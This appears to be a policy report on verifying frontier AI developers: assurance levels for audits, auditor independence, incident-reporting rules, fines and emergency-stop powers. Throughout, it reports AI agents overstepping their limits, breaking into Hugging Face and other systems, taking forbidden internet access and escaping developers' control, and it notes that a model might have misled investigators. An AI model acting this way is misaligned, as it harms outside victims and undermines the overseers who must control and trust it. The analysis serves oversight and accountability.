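Companies rarely publish the details needed to judge their tests and safety cases. In the sample safety case, for example, a reader would need to know which version of the filters the testers attacked for 500 hours, and whether the company left out an unfavorable result. Some of these details should stay secret because they would help an attacker, and others would mean little to anyone who has never run such a test.

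Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers. They propose audits in which independent experts examine confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on. They found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer, and some developers didn't name the evaluators they had used. With deeper access, British and American government testers have found safety problems in unreleased models that the developers then fixed.

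### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same company can justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference explicit. The last column of the table applies each level to the claim that a company followed its own rules when it released a model.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
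|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Prompts and answers from several versions of one system; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | The rules have no glaring gaps, and tests of this system found no obvious danger |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; decision records; staff interviews | That the samples are typical and nobody is deliberately deceiving the auditor | Staff followed the rules for this release, and repeated tests gave the results the company reported |
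| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights; all relevant records; live monitoring | That nobody has tampered with the monitoring | Staff follow the rules for every release, and no large training run went undeclared |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus the chips and short-notice visits | Almost nothing | The claim holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat |

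The biggest practical difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. The first two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness, but a company that hid a second, more dangerous model would probably not be caught. An auditor at AAL-3 would have a good chance of finding it, because the model would have used computing power that the company had to account for.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable and cited METR's review of an Anthropic risk report as one of the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy brief from an American think tank, warns that leading evaluators, including METR and the US government's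 testing centre, lack the time and access for rigorous tests. That suggests AAL-2 is not yet routine, even if it is technically possible. A law could require every frontier developer to meet AAL-1 now and set a date for the leading companies to reach AAL-2, roughly as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

They estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top levels several million a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. The computing needed to investigate a single accident can cost as much as an entire AAL-1 audit. METR used about $400,000 of computing in six days when it examined how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

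### The bodies that check

Laws and bills assign the checking to private auditors, evaluators stationed inside companies, and government agencies. These three groups differ most in whether they can require companies to give them access.

| Body | Legal access | Staff and money | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors under Illinois law | Large developers must have a yearly independent audit | Private firms | No audits before 2028 |
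| California's verification organisations and registered auditors | None of their own; the state sets conditions for the auditors | Private and nonprofit bodies | The state has until January 2028 to act on selecting verifiers |
| Embedded evaluators under AB 1 | The state would assign them to large developers | Not yet known | Only a bill |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement with each developer | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | A developer can refuse |
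| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | By agreement with each developer | Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | A developer can refuse |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and access to a model | 36 people in the unit that evaluates models | Too few people for the number of models |

The Illinois audits are the firmest commitment to private checking because developers cannot opt out. But the law builds on each developer's own safety framework, so a clean audit may show only that the developer followed rules it wrote itself.

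California started with the auditors instead. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws, described in *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a CalMatters report reprinted by Lost Coast Outpost. The first, SB 813, gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", which must have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and will each report to the legislature every year. The second, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. An early version, summarised in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), set minimum standards for any AI audit required by state statute. It is sensible to license auditors before requiring audits, but until the state requires audits, a developer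 with something to hide can choose not to hire an auditor.

The original SB 813 would also have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless a person injured by the model could show otherwise. This clause, which legislators dropped, would have encouraged companies to seek certification, but also to seek the most lenient certifier. It would also have weakened the liability that critics of regulation want to rely on.

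AB 1, introduced in December, would have the state assign embedded evaluators to the largest developers, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with continuing access, so she can follow a decision as staff make it, while a visiting auditor has to reconstruct it from records. The United States similarly stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, but those inspectors are government employees, and the nuclear regulator limits how long each can stay at one plant. An inspector who works alongside the staff for years may come to see problems as they do.

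Government testers have an advantage over private auditors because intelligence agencies can tell them which attacks hostile groups are planning. But their access to models still follows a division that the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) described. The EU wrote a testing mandate into law, while Britain and the United States relied on companies' voluntary commitments. Companies have less reason to cooperate when testing is likely to reveal serious problems, so voluntary access is least reliable in the cases where testing is most needed.

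Under powers that took effect in August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through the developer's online interface or by other technical means, including source code. The Next Web reports that a scientific panel of 60 members can issue a formal alert about a dangerous model, which allows the Commission to investigate. A third of the panel's members can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

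But when these powers took effect, the unit that will use them had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If each works 220 days a year, the unit has 7,920 working days a year. If ten companies each released four models a year, the unit would have 198 working days per model, less than one person's working year, even if it did nothing else. An AAL-2 audit takes a team several months. The office will therefore have to pick a few models to examine closely or hire outside experts.

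Governments are trying to share the work of checking AI systems. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, includes guidance on third-party evaluators. The network's ten members include the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Shared methods would let a small country use a test that a larger one had run, although they don't give anyone a right of access.

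Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and adapt too slowly, and that one agency should not hold all the power over AI oversight. The staffing figures support the argument about hiring. The argument about concentrated power matters to anyone who fears that officials will abuse a power to block models. But private auditing has a poor record in some other industries, for reasons that also apply to AI.

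### How audits fail

Auditors often depend on the companies they examine. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. An honest report would have put that yearly income at risk. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001.

AI evaluators often worry more about losing access than losing fees. Bauer-Kahan told CalMatters that evaluators admit to being careful "because we want them to let us back in". A financial auditor who loses one client can seek work from thousands of others, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an evaluator who annoys two of them may have little left to evaluate.

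METR's work on the Hugging Face attack illustrates this dependence, even though METR published an account that embarrassed OpenAI. OpenAI provided the $400,000 of computing for free. METR used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. People could have read only a small part of the material in six days, so the realistic alternative was to use another company's model, with someone other than OpenAI paying for it.

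Auditors can also be too close to the industry without taking its money directly. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links between AI companies and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the head of one member organisation used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the bodies that checked for pollution.

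These links don't show that any finding was wrong, and Bak-Coleman acknowledges that his argument is about structure rather than anyone's intentions. Few people can read a frontier model's training logs, and most of them learned how at an AI company. Excluding all of them would leave auditors who were independent but easy to fool, so it is more useful to ask which ties a rule should prohibit. According to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the employment check in the forum's own standard, AEF-1, misses people who recently left a developer or have a job offer from one, and the standard does nothing about a developer's power to refuse access next time. Cooling-off periods would deal with the job ties. The access problem is harder because it exists even if everyone involved is honest.

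Other audits fail because their scope is too narrow. Until 2010 the French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system by examining procedures and documents more than the implants. It announced its visits in advance, so staff had time to hide the silicone. French officials discovered the fraud after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By contrast, Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that certifies electrical products, tests the product and then sends inspectors to the factory unannounced.

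An AI auditor could make a similar mistake by examining only a company's best-known model. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer also has research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit of the public model may be correct and still mislead anyone who treats it as an assessment of the whole company.

Auditors also fail when they accept documents they could have checked at the source. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in Asian bank accounts probably did not exist. According to press reports, its auditors had relied for several years on papers from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank. An AI auditor who relies on a company's summary of its test results is in much the same position. At AAL-2, the auditor would rerun some of the tests and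 confirm that the model examined is the one customers are using.

Even a sound audit goes out of date when the company changes its model or filters. Brundage and colleagues suggest basing the audit schedule on how quickly each thing changes. Auditors would review management and safety culture once or twice a year, examine training runs and releases as they happen, and use software to monitor the live service continuously for changes.

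### Making auditors more independent

The best evidence on remedies comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment there, published in 2013, in which some factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they checked went on to pollute less.

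The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Measuring smoke is also much simpler than judging a frontier model. But the experiment addressed the same problem Bauer-Kahan describes, and it supports the part of AB 1 that has the state assign the evaluators. The industry can still pay for the evaluations. American nuclear operators fund most of their regulator's budget through compulsory fees, but they can't choose their inspectors or stop paying after a bad report.

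In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to accept five strict conditions. Evaluators should be independent, with no payment that depends on their findings. Each company should host several evaluating organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators should also be open about their methods and findings, be protected from retaliation, and have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees. The letter does not rule out a fixed fee from the developer. But if the developer also decides whether to renew the contract, the fee depends on the findings in practice, which weakens the ban on conditional payments. The Forum also wants funding to continue after an unflattering report, and a public fund could guarantee that better than a company's promise could.

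Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, though questions remain about both the science and the evaluators' independence. Voluntary arrangements give evaluators practice before the law requires audits, but they can't solve the access problem because companies can withdraw access.

Somebody also has to check the auditors. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects accounting firms and can bar them from auditing listed companies. The board found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023. It picks risky audits to inspect, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Even so, the result shows how often professionals with detailed standards and decades of experience fall short.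 Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI. California could build one from its new registry. A June 2026 version of SB 813, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, listed grounds for removing an auditor, including conflicts of interest, false statements in a report and poor records.

### Checks that depend less on the company's word

An auditor can read every document a company hands over and still not know about a model the company never mentioned. Training a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, though, so the auditor can ask the company to account for all of its chips. The amount of training that a gap in the records could hide is:

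hidden operations = unexplained chips × operations per second × time

A leading AI chip of 2023 can perform about 10^15 operations a second and achieves perhaps 40% of that in training. Suppose a company has 10,000 such chips, and its records account for what 9,000 of them did over a year. The other 1,000 could have performed 1,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7), or about 1.3 × 10^25, operations, which is enough to train a model above the EU's threshold. For a company with 100,000 chips, a gap of 1% would be enough. Rough records are therefore almost useless for ruling out an unreported training run of this size, and auditors should compare them with evidence the company did not produce, such as electricity bills and chip makers' sales.

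Features built into chips could make the records harder to fake. Some AI chips already hold a secret key from the factory and can use it to sign a statement about the software they are running. An auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips also occasionally store a short fingerprint of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce training records that matched them.

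Inspectors could detect a secret training run by checking a small random sample of chips. If a tenth of the chips took part in the run, the chance that a sample of 30 would include none of them is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If only 1% took part, inspectors would need to check about 300 chips for the same confidence. Both figures assume that the inspectors have a complete list of chips. Chips in a secret data centre would be missing from that list, so inspectors would also have to trace chips from the factory.

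Similar hardware can protect the developer's secrets during an audit. A "secure enclave" is a sealed part of a chip that runs a program without letting the computer's owner see inside. An evaluator can load her test questions into the enclave and the developer can load the model, without either seeing the other's material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

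Brundage and colleagues think the highest assurance level might eventually let the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety. Arms control offers a precedent. Under a 1987 treaty banning certain missiles, American inspectors spent years outside the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, checking what came out without seeing how the factory built its missiles. An AI agreement would need equally limited checks, because neither country would open its best models to the other.

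AI is harder to verify than missiles in several ways. Better training methods keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous model requires, whereas a missile stays the same size. Many chips already in use lack the features needed for verification, and a state can take apart the chips in a building it owns. Each side would also have to trust hardware that the other might have designed. In July 2025 Chinese officials summoned the American company NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in chips it sold to China. NVIDIA denied that its chips had hidden access, but the episode shows how China might react to an American monitoring device. The two countries would probably have to design and inspect such a device together.

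With current methods, rival states could perhaps verify a promise to declare their largest data centres, because such buildings and their power supply are visible to satellites. Verifying a limit on very large training runs would require the chip records that Shavit describes, which have not been tried at that scale. States are much further from being able to verify a ban on giving models a particular dangerous ability, because an inspector would have to examine what the computing was for, and a company can retrain an existing model with a tiny share of its chips.

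### How to read an audit report

Financial auditors complain of an "expectations gap" because the public thinks a clean audit rules out fraud, which auditors never promised. AI audits will have the same problem. For example, the finding "We found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks" may be based on three weeks of sending prompts to one model. These questions help a reader judge how far to rely on such a finding.

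| Question | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: what did the auditor examine? | Internal models, security and management, with a list of what was left out | Only the best-known public product |
| Access: what could the auditor see? | Logs, model internals and private interviews, with a list of claims taken on trust | Documents and demonstrations that the company selected |
| Independence: who chose and paid the auditor? | A public body chose the auditor, and the report discloses past jobs and job offers | The company chose the auditor and can end the contract after a bad report |
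| Date: does the finding still apply? | A named model version, test dates and the changes that would cancel the finding | No version number, or a major update since the tests |
| Findings withheld: who edited the report? | A count of the cuts with a reason for each, and a full copy for the regulator | The company approved the text, and nobody discloses what it removed |

The last question is the hardest to answer from outside, because readers can't detect a careful cut. As a partial solution, Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that evaluators should see the company's full risk report and publish their opinion of whether the cuts in the public version were justified. Auditors who are refused access can also treat the refusal as evidence. Financial auditors who can't obtain enough evidence must qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Under the same rule, AI auditors could not call a model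 safe if the company had kept them from examining it.

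## Incident reports, penalties and the power to stop

Dangers found by auditors or reported by developers will continue to threaten the public unless a public authority can make the company change what it is doing. California's first major test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state already had a law on reporting AI incidents, but officials said the attack did not meet its threshold. In November the state sued OpenAI under much older laws.

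### What developers must report, and how fast

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. According to the findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), timely reports are essential for officials to monitor new dangers and respond to them. Other laws and bills have the same aim but set different deadlines.

| Rule | What counts | Deadline |
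|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Four kinds of incident, two of which require a death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Close to California's definition since the amendments of March 2026 | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice (in use) | Serious incidents in which the company's model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
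| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Similar to SB 53, but theft of weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| AB 1 (Californian bill) | SB 53's incidents plus loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026 | 24 hours; one hour if there is an imminent danger to life |

The EU's Code allows more time to report a death than a cyberattack. This seems reasonable, because a cyberattack may still be spreading and investigators often need days to work out whether a chatbot contributed to a death. After the first report, the company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

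When the reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its models to the attack, so even if the law had applied, the company would have had until 4 August to report it, more than three weeks after the break-in began. This rule also favours developers that monitor their models poorly, because they discover less. In the July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives, the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough for "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. In late May, OpenAI staff noticed an agent with forbidden internet access, and a prosecutor could argue that the 72 hours started then.

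### Why the July attack may not have counted

State officials said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether it did, and adds that much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from companies' voluntary reports.

The disagreement comes from the definition. Tampering with a model's weights, stealing them or losing control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in July. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the damage in July was far too small to be catastrophic under the law.

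The attack arguably fits the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in tests designed to provoke it doesn't count, but OpenAI was testing hacking. The company could still reply that its agents exploited weak controls without deceiving anyone. All four kinds cover only models above SB 53's compute threshold, which may also have excluded the attack.

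The definition's main flaw is that it mostly requires someone to have been hurt. If an agent broke into a hospital's network and left without changing anything, the state would still want to know before the next attempt. The vetoed SB 1047 would probably have covered the July attack, because its definition included a critical failure of a developer's controls that demonstrably increased the risk of severe harm, even if no harm followed. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier one. In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

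A definition can also be too broad. The FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control" as an incident but doesn't define it, so a strict reading might include an agent that opens one forbidden web page. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. If five developers each had 80 such events a year, the state would receive about eight reports a week. A small team could read those, but it would struggle if companies tried to protect themselves by reporting every blocked web request.

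Rules could require companies to report quickly when a model enters someone else's computer system, disables monitoring or copies its own weights, and to summarize lesser events monthly. All of these events leave traces in records, so an inspector could check whether a company had left any out.

Companies also need a reason to report near misses that nobody else would notice. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA, which does not regulate them. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoid a fine or suspension. The programme receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. An AI law could similarly waive the fine for an incident that a developer reports on time, and impose a much larger one for hiding it.

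### Confidential reports and whistleblowers

The California Legislature exempted SB 53's incident reports from public records requests. Officials may share them with legislators, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" trade secrets and security. Companies' trade secrecy claims may further limit what is disclosed (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary. The first summary could leave out the attack on Hugging Face if the office counts only incidents that meet the legal definition.

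Some secrecy is necessary because a report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. That reason no longer applies once the developer fixes the flaw, so a law could require publication after a fixed delay, perhaps six months, unless the developer shows that publishing the report would still be dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues list fuller incident reporting among the changes that California still has to make.

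Employees often know about a danger before officials do. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities or to colleagues able to deal with the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update.

However, the law's main protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not cover a contractor, or an engineer who maintains servers and sees an agent where it shouldn't be. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but a dangerous test may be legal. AB 1 would strengthen the protections, and it should extend them to anyone who works on a frontier model or the computers it runs on.

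Some agencies also pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. SB 53's largest fine, $1 million per violation, would limit any similar reward. At 30%, someone who risked their career to report a violation would get at most $300,000, which is less than many frontier researchers earn in a year.

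### From a question to an emergency stop

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in 1992 that regulators get the best results by starting with persuasion and escalating only if a company resists. To do this, a regulator needs sanctions of increasing severity. If it has only a warning letter and a total ban, a company will expect it not to impose the ban.

| Step | Who can take it now in the EU and the United States | Who would gain it under a proposal |
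|---|---|---|
| Demand information | European Commission; California's attorney general, by subpoena | California's Office of Emergency Services in an emergency (AB 1) |
| Order a correction | European Commission; a Californian judge, at the attorney general's request | Federal judges, at the request of federal or state attorneys general (FRONTIER Act) |
| Fine | European Commission: up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. California: up to $1 million per violation. New York from January 2027: up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Federal judges: up to $1 million per violation for each day it lasts (FRONTIER Act) |
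| Restrict or recall a released model | European Commission | US Commerce Secretary (FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI Act draft) |
| Stop training or internal use in an emergency | No explicit power in AI law; a judge might order it under general law | California's Office of Emergency Services (AB 1); US Commerce Secretary (FRONTIER Act) |

The European Commission has almost all of these powers, but most frontier training takes place outside the EU. The laboratories are in California, but the state can fine them only small amounts under SB 53. The export-control law that the federal government used against Anthropic in June only controls who receives a technology, so it would be little help against a model that endangered Americans from inside an American company.

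### When a fine deters

For a developer with $60 billion in annual revenue, California's largest fine for one violation, $1 million, would equal about nine minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual revenue, would be $1.8 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

Whether either fine deters the company depends on what it gains by breaking the rule. Suppose it can release a model a month early by skipping a required test, and the model will add 5% to its revenue. The extra month brings in $250 million, of which perhaps $100 million is profit. A company that cares only about money will break the rule if:

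gain > chance of detection × penalty

The next table gives the expected cost of several penalties, to compare with the $100 million gain.

| Penalty | Full cost | Expected cost if the chance of detection is 20% | Expected cost if it is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine of $1 million | $1 million | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| $1 million a day for 90 days | $90 million | $18 million | $4.5 million |
| Giving up the extra profit | $100 million | $20 million | $5 million |
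| A six-month suspension of the new model | $600 million | $120 million | $30 million |
| 3% of yearly revenue | $1.8 billion | $360 million | $90 million |

The $1 million fine would not deter this company even if detection were certain. Prosecutors might find several violations in one release, but they would need 100 to cancel the gain. Making the company give up its profit deters it only if detection is certain, because it keeps the money whenever it isn't caught. At a 20% chance of detection, only the suspension and the 3% fine deter it, and at 5% none of the penalties in the table do.

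Doubling the chance of detection deters as much as doubling the penalty. Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers therefore add to deterrence, and they also reveal the danger.

The calculation leaves out lost customers, lawsuits and managers' consciences, all of which make companies more careful than the formula predicts. But regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. The largest fine so far under the EU's privacy law, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was a little over a quarter of the maximum, which is 4% of yearly revenue. If the Commission were equally restrained with the hypothetical developer, the fine would be about $500 million, just enough to cancel the gain if the chance of detection were 20%.

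Managers may also worry more about their own liability than about the company's money. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers, and the company paid them $100,000 and kept quiet. Uber later paid American states $148 million, and a jury convicted its former security chief of crimes connected with the cover-up. A law could require a named executive to sign each incident report and hold that executive responsible for deliberate lies. Punishing honest mistakes the same way would discourage careful people from taking the job.

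### Enforcement up to December 2026

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal questions to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about evaluation, risk, incidents and security. The office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. A request for information is the mildest formal step, but a developer that ignores one or gives a misleading answer can be fined.

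According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many safety incidents they had recorded, where these had affected the EU, and how they had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Three advocacy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Their open letter also asked the EU to check companies' statements about computing use and test results, because the EU's strictest rules rely on developers' own declarations.

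California officials went further in less time. Attorney General Rob Bonta began an investigation in September and had subpoenaed OpenAI by 2 October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Fifteen states had already jointly demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta sued on 16 November.

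In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and of misleading the public about its safeguards. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked other targets, including foreign government databases with sensitive health information. It also says the company answered subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with the attorney general, and that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI company has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

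No court has yet ruled on these allegations. In its own account of the attack, OpenAI describes warnings that managers missed, which supports part of the case. Its complaint about unequal treatment has some merit, because other developers have had similar incidents. That is a reason to investigate those developers too, but it doesn't excuse OpenAI.

Bonta relied on California's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which gave him more options than SB 53. He has asked a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged practices. Fines for unfair competition are capped at $2,500 per violation, but a court can count many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on more than 200,000 violations.

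One disadvantage is that these lawsuits can take many years. Californian authorities sued lead paint manufacturers in 2000, later relied on the same nuisance law, and settled for $305 million in 2019. Developers also can't tell in advance exactly what a judge will call a nuisance, whereas a good AI statute would specify the precautions developers must take.

SB 53 may still lead to a case of its own. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released its Astra models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). SB 53 makes such promises binding, so the case would be simple to prove if the allegation is correct, though the penalty might equal only a few minutes of OpenAI's revenue.

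### Liability and insurance

A fine goes to the government, so a company harmed by an escaped agent needs a separate right to compensation. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's fines, and the law passed without the liability provisions in earlier drafts (Winshell, 2025, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*). Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI under ordinary law, but would have to pay its own lawyers and prove its losses. Mandatory incident reports would help victims if courts could see them, because the details of an attack are usually in the developer's records.

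Insurance can make sure there is money to pay victims. Operators of large American nuclear reactors must buy $500 million of private cover for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. A similar pool for frontier AI developers would cover a far larger disaster than one company's policy could and give each developer a financial interest in its rivals' safety.

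Insurers may also reward precautions with lower premiums. An insurer that expects a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million claim has to charge at least $5 million a year. Containment that halves the risk would save the developer $2.5 million a year, which is trivial for a company with $60 billion in revenue. Insurers would have more influence if the law prohibited training frontier models without insurance, because they could then stop a careless developer from training by refusing to insure it. But they may refuse everyone, since they have no record of past catastrophes to price from. Several American insurers asked regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies.

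The FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers, the private organisations that check developers, from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a firm with 50 employees might never agree to assess a model that could cause billions in damage. But this much protection removes most of the financial incentive to be thorough. The bill partly compensates by letting the government revoke a verifier's licence when models it approved prove unsafe. A cap on damages, backed by insurance, would preserve more of the financial incentive.

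### Stopping a model without abusing the power

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so an order that took effect only after a court hearing would probably have come too late. AB 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek. Giving officials the power to do this within hours also creates a risk that they will misuse it.

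In September 1972, as the *Washington Post* was investigating Watergate, President Nixon said on tape that the paper would have "damnable" problems renewing its television licences. Challengers, some of them Nixon's associates, then contested the licences of two of its Florida stations. The stations kept their licences, but the defence cost the company over $1 million. An official could put similar pressure on an AI developer whose model gave unwelcome answers, and the threat might work without a formal order.

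To issue an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", state the facts and reasons in writing, and apply any relevant technical methods the department had published. The order would have to describe the danger, set a timetable, and explain what would end the order. It could be limited to certain users, purposes or means of access, which matters because stopping every service would cost the company with $60 billion in annual revenue about $164 million a day.

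The main weakness is that the ground for an order is vague. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which mostly repeats the term. The Secretary, a political appointee, must consult the department's Under Secretary for AI security but can ignore the advice. It would be better to require evidence of a specific event or test result, such as a model attacking outside computers or a safeguard failing to prevent biological misuse.

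A time limit would make abuse harder to sustain. In American federal courts, a restraining order issued without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days, and a judge can extend it once for the same length. An AI statute could let an official stop a model for 14 days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The developer should be able to appeal from the first day, but the order should remain in force until the judge decides. Judges would need independent technical advisers and could review secret evidence in private. Officials should publish every order within a few days, leaving out only details that would help an attacker, so the public can see whether they treat friendly and unfriendly companies alike.

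The drawback of these safeguards is that an official who must produce a test result may hesitate when the only evidence is two worrying log entries and an engineer's concerns. Short orders therefore need less proof than long ones. A 48-hour pause on one internal model does little damage if the suspicion is wrong, while a six-month ban on a public service could ruin a company and disrupt its customers.

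### Washington, the states and other countries

A federal law may override California's powers. The draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on model development for three years, but its sponsors had not formally introduced it by early December. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, California could not enforce AB 1's rules on model development until mid-2030.

Companies have good reasons to want one national rule. Three states with different incident definitions could require three reports on the same event, and a federal agency could combine the reports with secret intelligence that states never see. The case for a national rule is weaker if it requires less than the state laws it replaces. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, 24 attorneys general opposed a plan to override state AI laws through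 the Federal Communications Commission, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

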